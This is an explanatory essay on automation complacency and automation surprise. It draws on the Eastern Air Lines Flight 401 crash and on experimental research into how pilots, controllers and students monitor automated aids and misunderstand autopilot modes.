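# Automation complacency and automation surprise in aviation and in cities

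## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Both ideas come from aviation, where pilots spent more of their time monitoring as autopilots and computers took over more of the flying. Researchers often combine the two into a single claim that supervisors check automated systems less as the systems become more reliable, while the systems still sometimes behave in ways nobody expected. If the claim is right, the rare failure happens when the supervisor is least ready for it. The claim now also matters in cities, where cars, trains and municipal software make or shape decisions with a person nominally in charge.

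### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

An accident near Miami in 1972 illustrates both halves of the claim. On the night of 29 December, a Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body jet that Eastern Air Lines had put into service that August, was approaching Miami from New York with 176 people on board. The green light that indicates the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), used the flight recorders to reconstruct the next eight minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

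The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and turned away from the airport. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then pulled out the light fitting and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain sent the second officer below the flight deck to look at the landing gear through an optical sight.

Pilots testified that the first officer would probably have set the autopilot to hold altitude. That function switched off if somebody pressed on the control wheel with enough force, 15 pounds for one of the aircraft's two autopilots and 20 for the other. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. The autopilot itself stayed engaged in "control wheel steering", a setting in which it keeps the nose at a steady angle and treats light pressure on the wheel as an instruction to change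 that angle. The only normal signs of the change were that a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels.

After about two minutes in which little happened, one or both pilots eased back the throttles. The NTSB thought this was deliberate, and that they were most probably correcting the airspeed while watching only the airspeed indicator. The autopilot was not holding altitude, so it did not compensate, and the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but nobody on the voice recording remarked on it. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display, knew that the display sometimes showed false readings for a few sweeps, and asked the crew how things were coming along. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two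 more died later of their injuries. The investigators found that nothing on the aircraft had failed except two burnt-out bulbs in the landing-gear light.

The NTSB named as probable cause the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. It also remarked, in terms very close to the modern claim, that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and that their supervision of the flight slips when more pressing tasks attract their attention. But the investigation also found evidence for a different explanation. Eastern's rules did not allow pilots to fly in control wheel steering, so they had little practice with it, and this crew did not know how light a touch would change the aircraft's attitude. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a survey of complacency research for the MITRE Corporation, instead cites the crash as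 a case of task distraction, the most common reason for failures to monitor in a set of 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992. A crew flying by hand can also be distracted, but one of the pilots would then have been holding the wheel. This accident alone cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

### The terms

In *supervisory control*, a machine carries out a task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. For example, a pilot may set an autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and then watch the altimeter. The person monitoring is often also the *human fallback*, whom designers or regulators expect to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

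Definitions of complacency have changed over the years, which affects what counts as evidence. In 1976 NASA began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports and removes the names. The US aviation regulator had asked NASA to run it because NASA had no power to regulate or punish, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The system's first quarterly report, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), defined complacency. In the wording that Gawron repeats, it is self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition describes a state of mind, so an investigator who applies it has to know what the operator was assuming.

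Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), two psychologists who reviewed the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, built a working definition from things that an observer can record. It has three parts:

1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
2. The person monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate.
3. The shortfall has a directly observable effect on how the system performs.

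Flight 401 meets all three, if the standard is the company's rule that one pilot must watch the aircraft's progress at all times. Many other cases are harder to place, because the second part requires a record of how often somebody looked. In one incident, for example, the pilots failed to notice that the device for levelling off at a chosen altitude had malfunctioned, and the aircraft went too low. They may have been complacent, or they may have been checking often enough and looked a moment too late. Some people in aviation would stop using the word. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, reports the criticism that the term is a "folk model", which substitutes one broad term for another instead of explaining the behaviour by breaking it into smaller parts.

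*Automation bias* is closely related to complacency. It means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a driver reverses into a low post because the parking sensor did not beep. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation from the automation, as when a driver turns the wrong way into a one-way street while following the navigation system. Cockpit examples can be less clear-cut. As a DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver, a false stall warning shook the control column. The airspeed and the angle of the nose were normal, but the crew believed the warning and aborted the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. This fits the definition of a commission error, but most passengers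 would want a crew to do the same if it had only a second to choose and the warning might be real.

A *mode* is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and how it interprets an input. Caps lock is a familiar example, since the same key types a different letter when it is on. On the L-1011, a light push on the control wheel changed the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering mode, but in altitude hold mode the aircraft kept its height unless the push was strong enough to cancel the mode. Later autopilots had more modes. A comment in Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* endorses the complaint that the latest ones have so many that pilots may become confused, especially as some modes change without any input from the pilot. Such confusion is one cause of automation surprises, but a simple malfunction or a mistake in setting up the equipment can also cause them. On another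 flight, the autopilot was following a programmed route when it turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The pilot noticed at once, but the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees before he acted.

Experimenters need a few measures besides. *Reliability* is the share of cases in which the automation does its task correctly. The *detection rate* is the share of the automation's failures that the supervising person notices in time. *Multiple-task load* means having manual tasks to perform while also monitoring the automation, as pilots usually do. If reliability is R and the detection rate is D, the share of cases in which something goes wrong and nobody catches it is

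(1 − R) × (1 − D).

In an invented example, an automated system's reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent while the share of failures its supervisor detects falls from 80 to 30 per cent. Uncaught failures then drop from 2 per cent of cases to 0.7 per cent. Overall safety has improved even though the supervisor has become much worse at detecting failures, so a falling detection rate does not by itself show that automation has done harm.

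### Where the claim came from

Accident investigators were using the word "complacency" before anyone had tested the idea. The contents list of the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* includes a paper titled "Complacency - It Kills".

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center turned the worry into research questions in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). They observed that papers on automation tended to open by saying that the human operator would in future be a monitor and that humans are not very good at monitoring. They accepted both statements and asked whether cockpit automation might already have gone past the optimum. Engineers could by then automate almost any function on the flight deck, so the question had become whether they should. Wiener and Curry also pointed out that warning systems are a form of automation,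 because they monitor while the pilot flies, the reverse of the arrangement with an autopilot.

Wiener and Curry drew on accidents, incident reports, interviews and letters, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. In one letter, an airline's flight training manager wrote that good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline had doubled their en-route training time. Wiener and Curry also credited automatic ground-proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain since 1974, although pilots complained of the false alarms.

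They retold Flight 401 under the heading "Failure to monitor" and wrote that the autopilot "had disengaged", but according to the NTSB's evidence it had not. The error is small but skews the account, because an autopilot that has turned off is easier to understand, and probably easier to notice, than one that is still on but performing a different function.

They were more tentative about reliability than many who came after them. They suggested that operators of very unreliable equipment will expect malfunctions and be adept at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment will seldom need to. The insidious case might be equipment in between, which works well enough to seem highly reliable but still fails often enough to cause harm. They offered this only as plausible, and it differs from the prediction that operators check steadily less as machines improve.

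A year later Wiener gave a seminar paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?", which is cited in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. In a survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey recorded the captains' opinions and didn't measure how they monitored, so it is evidence of the profession's firm belief in complacency but not of how often complacency causes accidents.

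### Bainbridge's ironies

The fullest early argument came from outside aviation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process industries, where operators monitor a plant from a control room, and used some examples from the cockpit. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is directly opposite to what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony more pointedly as a solution that makes the problem larger.

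Her argument starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate the operator's role. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble in operation. More important, designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, often with little support for doing them. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

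Taking over requires skill with the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Taking over also requires an understanding of the process, which people build up and keep by using it, and a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that picture, but someone who has been monitoring and must step in suddenly has no such time. The process is also probably misbehaving at that point and calls for unusual actions, so the job needs more skill than average just when the operator has had the least practice. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people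 who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

In her account, monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance from 1950 onwards had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Where a computer makes the decisions, she called monitoring "an impossible task", because the owners installed the computer to decide faster than a person and on more information. A person therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

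The last step of her argument is the most relevant to the claim about reliability. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

The steps of the argument fit together well, but some have stronger support than others. The vigilance studies mostly tested whether people could detect simple signals such as a light. Wiener and Curry had already warned that monitoring an aircraft involves calculation, memory and several sources of information at once, so researchers would have to test the old findings again on harder tasks. On the loss of manual skill, they had reports from people who trained pilots, but they knew of no accident in which investigators had named it as a contributing factor. The claim about take-over seems the strongest, because it needs no theory of attention and follows from leaving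 a person only the hardest cases.

### The systems at issue and the four views

The National Academies noted in a study of air traffic control that most of what researchers know about people and automation comes from cockpits, with a smaller share from factories and process control. The relevant aviation systems are autopilots, flight management computers and conflict warnings. Flight management computers store the route and calculate the path and speed that the autopilot follows. Conflict warnings alert a pilot or controller when two aircraft are getting too close.

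Cities also use automation. *Driver assistance* steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise continuously. A *driverless vehicle* needs no human driver to supervise it within its permitted area and conditions. Train control systems keep trains apart and on some lines drive them. Municipal algorithms score or sort cases, such as applications for a benefit, often for an official who makes the final decision. Aviation's terms are already used outside aviation. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* reports that US investigators wrote of "automation complacency" after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while its operator was looking at her phone. But findings from the cockpit may not fully apply in cities, because drivers have far less training than pilots, and a benefits officer who approves a computer's suggestion may never learn that it was wrong.

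Four views of the claim compete, and they disagree about where the trouble lies and whether it is worth worrying about:

- People with other work to do move their attention away from a machine that seldom fails and so miss its failures, as volunteers did in the flight-simulation experiments of *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* when the automation's reliability stayed constant.
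- Surprises come mainly from how engineers build the machine, with modes that are hard to tell apart and changes that are hard to see, and would catch out an attentive operator too.
- "Complacency" is a name that people give after an accident to behaviour that was sensible before it, since nobody can check everything and a reliable machine deserves few checks.
- Better machines prevent more harm than the lost vigilance causes, so the exchange is worth making.

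## The view that reliable automation draws attention away

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Dietrich Manzey, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with colleagues, produced most of the experimental evidence that people check a reliable machine too little because their attention goes elsewhere. In their account, the person supervising the machine is usually busy with something else. Flight 401 is close to this pattern, since its crew left the altitude to the autopilot while they worked on a light bulb.

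### How the habit forms

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. A hypothetical pilot, for example, steers by hand, manages the fuel and is also supposed to watch some engine gauges that a computer monitors.

At first the pilot glances at the gauges often. The computer catches every fault, and the pilot comes to trust it. Steering goes visibly wrong within seconds if the pilot neglects it, but nothing seems to happen when the pilot ignores the gauges, so the pilot checks them less often. The pilot may even steer a little better, and gets no sign that skipping a glance was a risk, because the computer is still catching the faults. The habit strengthens with time. When the computer does miss a fault, the needle is plainly in the red, but the pilot doesn't notice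 because they are looking at something else.

This view depends mostly on the lack of a penalty for failing to check. Not checking has no consequences unless a fault occurs and the computer misses it. If the computer catches 99 of every 100 faults, a pilot who never looks at the gauges will suffer no consequences from those 99. Someone who learns from results will therefore learn to stop looking, and a more reliable computer leaves fewer experiences that could correct the habit.

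A failure that the pilot notices should have the opposite effect. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures of an automated aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did. One bad experience can therefore undo a lot of trust, but someone using a very reliable machine may go years without one.

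In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation so heavily that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. They listed factors that affect monitoring, including the person's workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuous its indicators are. So even the people who developed this view did not attribute monitoring failures solely to the operator's state of mind.

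This explanation differs from the older one about vigilance, on which Bainbridge relied. In the older explanation, people tire of watching a display where little happens. Researchers can test the two by giving people nothing to do except watch. Those people should do badly if the vigilance explanation is right, but well if the problem is that attention moves to other tasks.

### Three tasks at once

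Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published such an experiment in 1993, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they tracked a target and managed the fuel manually while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

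The routine caught about 88 per cent of malfunctions at its high reliability setting and a little over half at its low setting. The setting stayed the same for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

The experimenters expected constant reliability to produce worse monitoring. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had proposed that people form an attitude to something when they first encounter it and keep that attitude as long as they encounter it in the same form, which she called premature cognitive commitment. A participant whose routine becomes more or less reliable every ten minutes has repeated reasons to reconsider how closely to watch it, while a participant whose routine stays equally reliable from the first session to the last has none.

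The results supported this. Participants detected 33 per cent of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure, whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied.

The result for monitoring alone is the most telling part of the study, because boredom cannot explain why people with less to do noticed more. Over the periods that Parasuraman and his colleagues tested, the competing work made people notice less. But each session lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as older vigilance studies found that people can keep watch, so somebody watching a quiet display for a whole night shift may still get bored.

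Participants caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability was steady, and 82 per cent when its reliability changed. These figures do not compare high reliability with low, so the experiment leaves open whether detection falls step by step as machines improve. Steady reliability still reduced detection enough to outweigh a real difference in the quality of the automation, if the 33 per cent also holds for the participants with the steady 88 per cent routine taken alone. That routine missed 12 per cent of malfunctions and those participants would have missed two-thirds of these, so about 8 per cent would have got past both. The alternating routine detected only about 70 per cent on average, but its more alert users caught 82 per cent of the rest, so only about 5 per cent got past both.

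### Pilots and controllers

Singh, Molloy and colleagues (1998) gave the same kind of simulation to experienced pilots, to address the objection that laboratory volunteers have no training and nothing at stake. The pilots also missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the research as a whole that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

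In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. They simulated a kind of traffic that planners were then considering, in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An automated aid pointed out aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other. The aid helped when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

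Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked. Those who missed the conflict had fixed their eyes on the radar display less often. Most experiments on complacency infer inattention from the missed failure and then use inattention to explain the miss, which is close to circular. A count of eye fixations provides independent evidence, as well as the record of looking that Parasuraman and Manzey's definition requires.

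### Following wrong advice

A second line of research, which Mosier and Skitka led, asked what people do when the automation gives advice and the advice is wrong.

This view began with *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which simulated an emergency that required crews to shut down an engine. Crews used either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. One electronic checklist, which sensed the aircraft's state automatically, pointed to the wrong engine, while the ordinary engine instruments showed that the other engine was in worse condition. Of the crews using that checklist, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using paper.

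A quarter of the pilots using the paper checklist made the same mistake, so the electronic checklist can account for at most 50 of the 75 percentage points recorded with it. The experimenters also compared crews who worked through the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. They concluded that working from memory had the same drawback as using the electronic version, because in both cases the procedure becomes more automatic and crews gather less information. If they are right, part of what they found was a general effect of routine, which can occur without a machine.

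In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens instead of most of the old dials. Aviation Today, a trade publication that interviewed Skitka, described the flights as simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Several times, the automation failed to do something and gave no warning, although the displays showed the failure. The pilots missed 55 per cent of these failures.

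The experimenters also programmed a false message that an engine was on fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire, none of which was present. Every pilot shut down the engine, or "virtually all" according to Aviation Today. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

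When they described their decisions, 67 per cent of the pilots recalled supporting evidence that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues reported that pilots were likely to "remember" the cues they would have expected. The pilots may have glanced at the engine instruments, expected signs of fire and seen them. Or they may not have looked at all and filled in the gap later, when asked to explain their decisions. Only the second explanation fits well with the idea that their attention was elsewhere.

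Shutting down an engine because of a fire warning is also not obviously foolish, since a twin-engined aircraft can fly on one engine and a real fire is much worse than a needless shutdown. But the result is hard to dismiss because the pilots endorsed the opposite policy once they had time to think. A more serious weakness is that every pilot in the study had the automation. With no comparison group flying without it, nobody can say how many of the missed events the pilots would have missed anyway.

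### With and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA made the missing comparison in 1999, using students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes in detail an experiment with the same design and matching results.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed others when any of four gauges went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had only the instruments, while the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the instruments were always right and that the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six of the events and recommended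 the wrong action for another six.

On the six silent events, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time and students without it 97 per cent. Everybody had the same map and gauges in front of them. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it on about 65 per cent of occasions, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. (At one point Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on the silent events at 65 per cent as well. Its own average of 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59, so this looks like a slip.)

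The aided students nevertheless did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the twelve where it did not. If the aid had failed on twice as many of the 100 events and the students had behaved the same way, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out.

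Two less prominent results are harder to reconcile with the theory of attention. If the aid had freed the students to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but the groups did not differ significantly. Both groups also rated the work as equally difficult and reported equal effort. Perhaps tracking already took so much of everyone's attention that there was no room to improve. But it seems just as likely that the aided students had stopped scanning the gauges and were waiting for a prompt, without directing the attention they saved to anything in particular.

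The other awkward result is that the students with the aid failed to check it even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

Skitka offered Aviation Today several explanations, most of them from social psychology. People take mental shortcuts. They make less effort when they share a task with a group, and they may treat a computer as a member of the group. They also feel less responsible for what someone else is handling, and they defer to authority, which a computer can seem to have. Her own data partly support the explanation about responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility missed more events that the aid did not flag (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong recommendations (0.66). But they filled in the questionnaire at the end, so some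 may have been describing what they had just noticed themselves doing.

If sharing a task is part of the problem, adding a second person might not help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" used the controls, while the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Across the whole experiment, individuals and pairs missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events and followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations. Having a partner made no significant difference to either. Students who have just met may not behave like an airline crew, but Skitka mentions that a parallel study with professional pilots in pairs also found automation bias.

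### Did they fail to look, or look and disregard it?

A person who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and trusted the machine anyway. The attention account holds only if the first case is common. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from misses and button presses, so Manzey and his colleagues built a task that records whether people looked at the evidence.

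Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do. The readings needed to confirm the diagnosis were hidden, and clicking on one revealed it for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm, so the experimenters could measure exactly how much of the necessary checking each person had done.

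Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. In one study 21 per cent of participants followed it, and in the other 75 per cent did. The participants who followed it had generally been accepting the aid's diagnoses without adequate checks. Only a minority of those who had looked at everything they needed followed the wrong advice. The tendency was also weaker among people who had seen the aid fail in training. This is the best evidence that automation bias and complacency have a common root, because the experimenters recorded the lack of checking separately from the error.

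This view does not cover every case. In their 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can end up following wrong advice in three ways. Some check incompletely, while others see the contradictory information but discount it, which is a bias in judgement. Others bring up the right readings on the screen but do not take them in, an effect the researchers compare to looking without seeing. Measuring attention by eye movements or clicks would miss this last group, because their recorded behaviour would look like checking.

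The kind of advice an aid gives may also matter. Manzey and colleagues recount a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) of pilots whose aircraft picked up ice in flight. One aid showed them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both improved decisions when they were accurate but left pilots worse off than with no aid when they were inaccurate, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, people were about equally prone to automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a remedy, or carried out the remedy once they approved it.

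Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, gave a reason why experienced pilots might overlook contradictions in plain view. Early pilots judged their position and height from landmarks, railway lines and the look of the ground. These clues were fallible, and with experience a pilot learned to read them at a glance. In a modern cockpit the instruments are so accurate that the pilot's main job is to check that they agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. A fire message with normal engine readings, for example, is a contradiction. Noticing it takes deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, and a skilled pilot's feel for what looks right is a poor substitute.

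Mosier thought that many, if not most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits came from failing to detect such inconsistencies, and she counted automation surprises among them. On her account, a crew is surprised when it has misread or misjudged its information about what the automation was doing. She also acknowledged that the displays often show a simple picture of a very complicated system, with data in layers that change with the mode. If the relevant fact is two layers down, it is harder to blame the pilot's attention.

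### How far the experiments reach

The researchers concede that their automation failed far more often than airliner automation does. In Skitka's experiment the aid was silent or wrong twelve times in about 67 minutes, or once every five and a half minutes. At its best, the 1993 routine missed one malfunction in eight. The experimenters needed enough failures to count, so they studied machines that no airline would accept. This could bias the results in either direction. People who see a failure every few minutes have far more reason to stay alert than an airline pilot, so the experiments may understate the problem. On the other hand, volunteers know that an experimenter has probably planted something, and they are not responsible for any passengers.

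The samples were small too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh divided 40 people between two experiments and several patterns of reliability. In their first experiment of 2012, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students among three kinds of aid and a group with none, or 14 per group if the groups were equal. A difference as large as that between 33 and 82 per cent can be credible even with small groups, but a finding of no difference, such as Skitka's on tracking, is less secure.

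Trust is the weakest part of this explanation, which holds that people come to trust a machine that works and so look elsewhere. In studies that measure both, how much people say they trust the automation is only loosely related to how they monitor it. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, as one would expect, but the correlations ran only from 0.28 to 0.44 in size. The largest accounts for about a fifth of the variation between students. Even the direction is open to some doubt, since Skitka writes in the text that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, the reverse of what the table's labels imply.

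The account could hold even if people form no opinion about the machine that a questionnaire could detect. They might shift their attention according to what has recently needed it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a later attempt to simulate the process on a computer, starts from the complaint that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it but had no strong psychological theory of it.

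Showing that people look less also doesn't show that they look too little. The life-support task has a definite list of readings that a careful person would check. But nobody had worked out how often a sensible person with two other jobs should look at the gauges in the 1993 experiment, so a low detection rate could be the result of a reasonable choice.

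## The view that surprises come from how the machine is designed

In the experiments on attention, anyone who looked at the right gauge could usually see the fault. But a pilot in a computerised cockpit may look at the instruments and still not know what the autopilot will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University, Charles Billings of NASA and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman therefore attribute surprises to the machine's design. In their view, the automation can do a great deal without new instructions from the pilot but gives little indication of what it is doing. Blaming inattention would then miss the cause, because the same machine could surprise an attentive pilot.

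### The argument about feedback

The title of Norman's 1990 paper attributes the problem with automation to "inappropriate feedback and interaction, not 'over-automation'". Norman compared the autopilot with a human first officer. A first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further to keep the wings level would mention it, and the captain would start looking for the reason. An autopilot makes the same correction, but the captain may get no sign of it until the autopilot can correct no further. Norman therefore wanted automation that keeps the crew informed, rather than less automation.

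Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described parts of cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

1. The automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
2. The pilot has gaps in their understanding of how it works.
3. The displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

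Woods and Sarter also objected to sorting accidents into human error and excessive automation. They quote a commentator who wrote in 1997 that "clear misuse of automation" contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft". They thought an aircraft could work exactly as its designers intended and still be in trouble if its crew misunderstood it. They called such events breakdowns in coordination between crew and machine. That phrase could become as vague as "complacency", so their case depends on showing how particular designs lead to particular surprises.

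### How a surprise develops

Much of their evidence concerns the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type a whole route into a keyboard unit, including the altitudes and speeds they want along the way. Or they can dial a single altitude, heading or speed on a separate panel and press a button for the mode that will achieve it. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

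Some surprises begin when a pilot's input has an unintended effect because the automation is not in the mode the pilot thinks it is in. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle, the aircraft keeps up its speed by pointing its nose down, and the automation ignores altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot could select this mode directly, but the automation also entered it if the pilot chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the one selected before.

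According to Sarter and Woods, that indirect route contributed to the accident. They inferred that the pilot had not realised the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover. The headline of the magazine article that Sarter and Woods cite for the crash said that the crew "improperly configured the aircraft", so the same event could support an explanation based on either machine design or crew error.

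The automation can also change mode without any pilot input at that moment, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a safety limit. If a 737-300 pilot selects a rate of climb so high that the aircraft starts to lose too much speed, the system switches from vertical-speed mode to one that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb may change sharply.

An instruction from much earlier in the flight can cause trouble too. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000 and they did not change the entry in the computer. The aircraft then stayed level past the point where the automatic descent should have begun. By the time the crew had worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set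 off an alert at air traffic control.

The displays usually contain the relevant information, but a pilot may have to combine a few letters on the flight display with a number on the panel and another number several pages deep in the keyboard unit. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly noticed a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. That can leave little time to correct the problem.

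Weak feedback also makes it harder for pilots to learn the system's rules. A pilot who doesn't notice an automatic mode change cannot discover that they had the rules wrong, and may carry the same misunderstanding into the next flight.

### What pilots reported and what they knew

Wiener found that about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods later put the same statement to 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked for specific examples. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed with the statement, and 45 per cent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had flown a similar cockpit before, 42 per cent still met surprises, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not.

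The response rate was 15 per cent, and pilots with an incident to report may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole. The incidents are more useful than the percentages. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned the modes that control the aircraft's vertical path. Another 54 concerned entering data, often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which needed different formats for the same entry. Pilots saw only an error message that the entry was invalid. In 28 reports the automation had changed mode on its own.

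Sarter also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they trained for the aircraft. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but many could not explain why the procedures worked, and they had difficulty in non-standard situations.

For a more controlled test, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers included tasks that matched the problem areas from the survey, and asked questions when the pilot was not busy.

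Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had difficulty with each of seven less routine ones. In one of these, the pilots had to say how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would do this in time.

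In another test, a pilot on final approach had to turn away as if to avoid other traffic, which meant getting out of the automatic approach mode. Seven pilots knew no way of doing this. Later the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. (The researchers did not time this precisely.)

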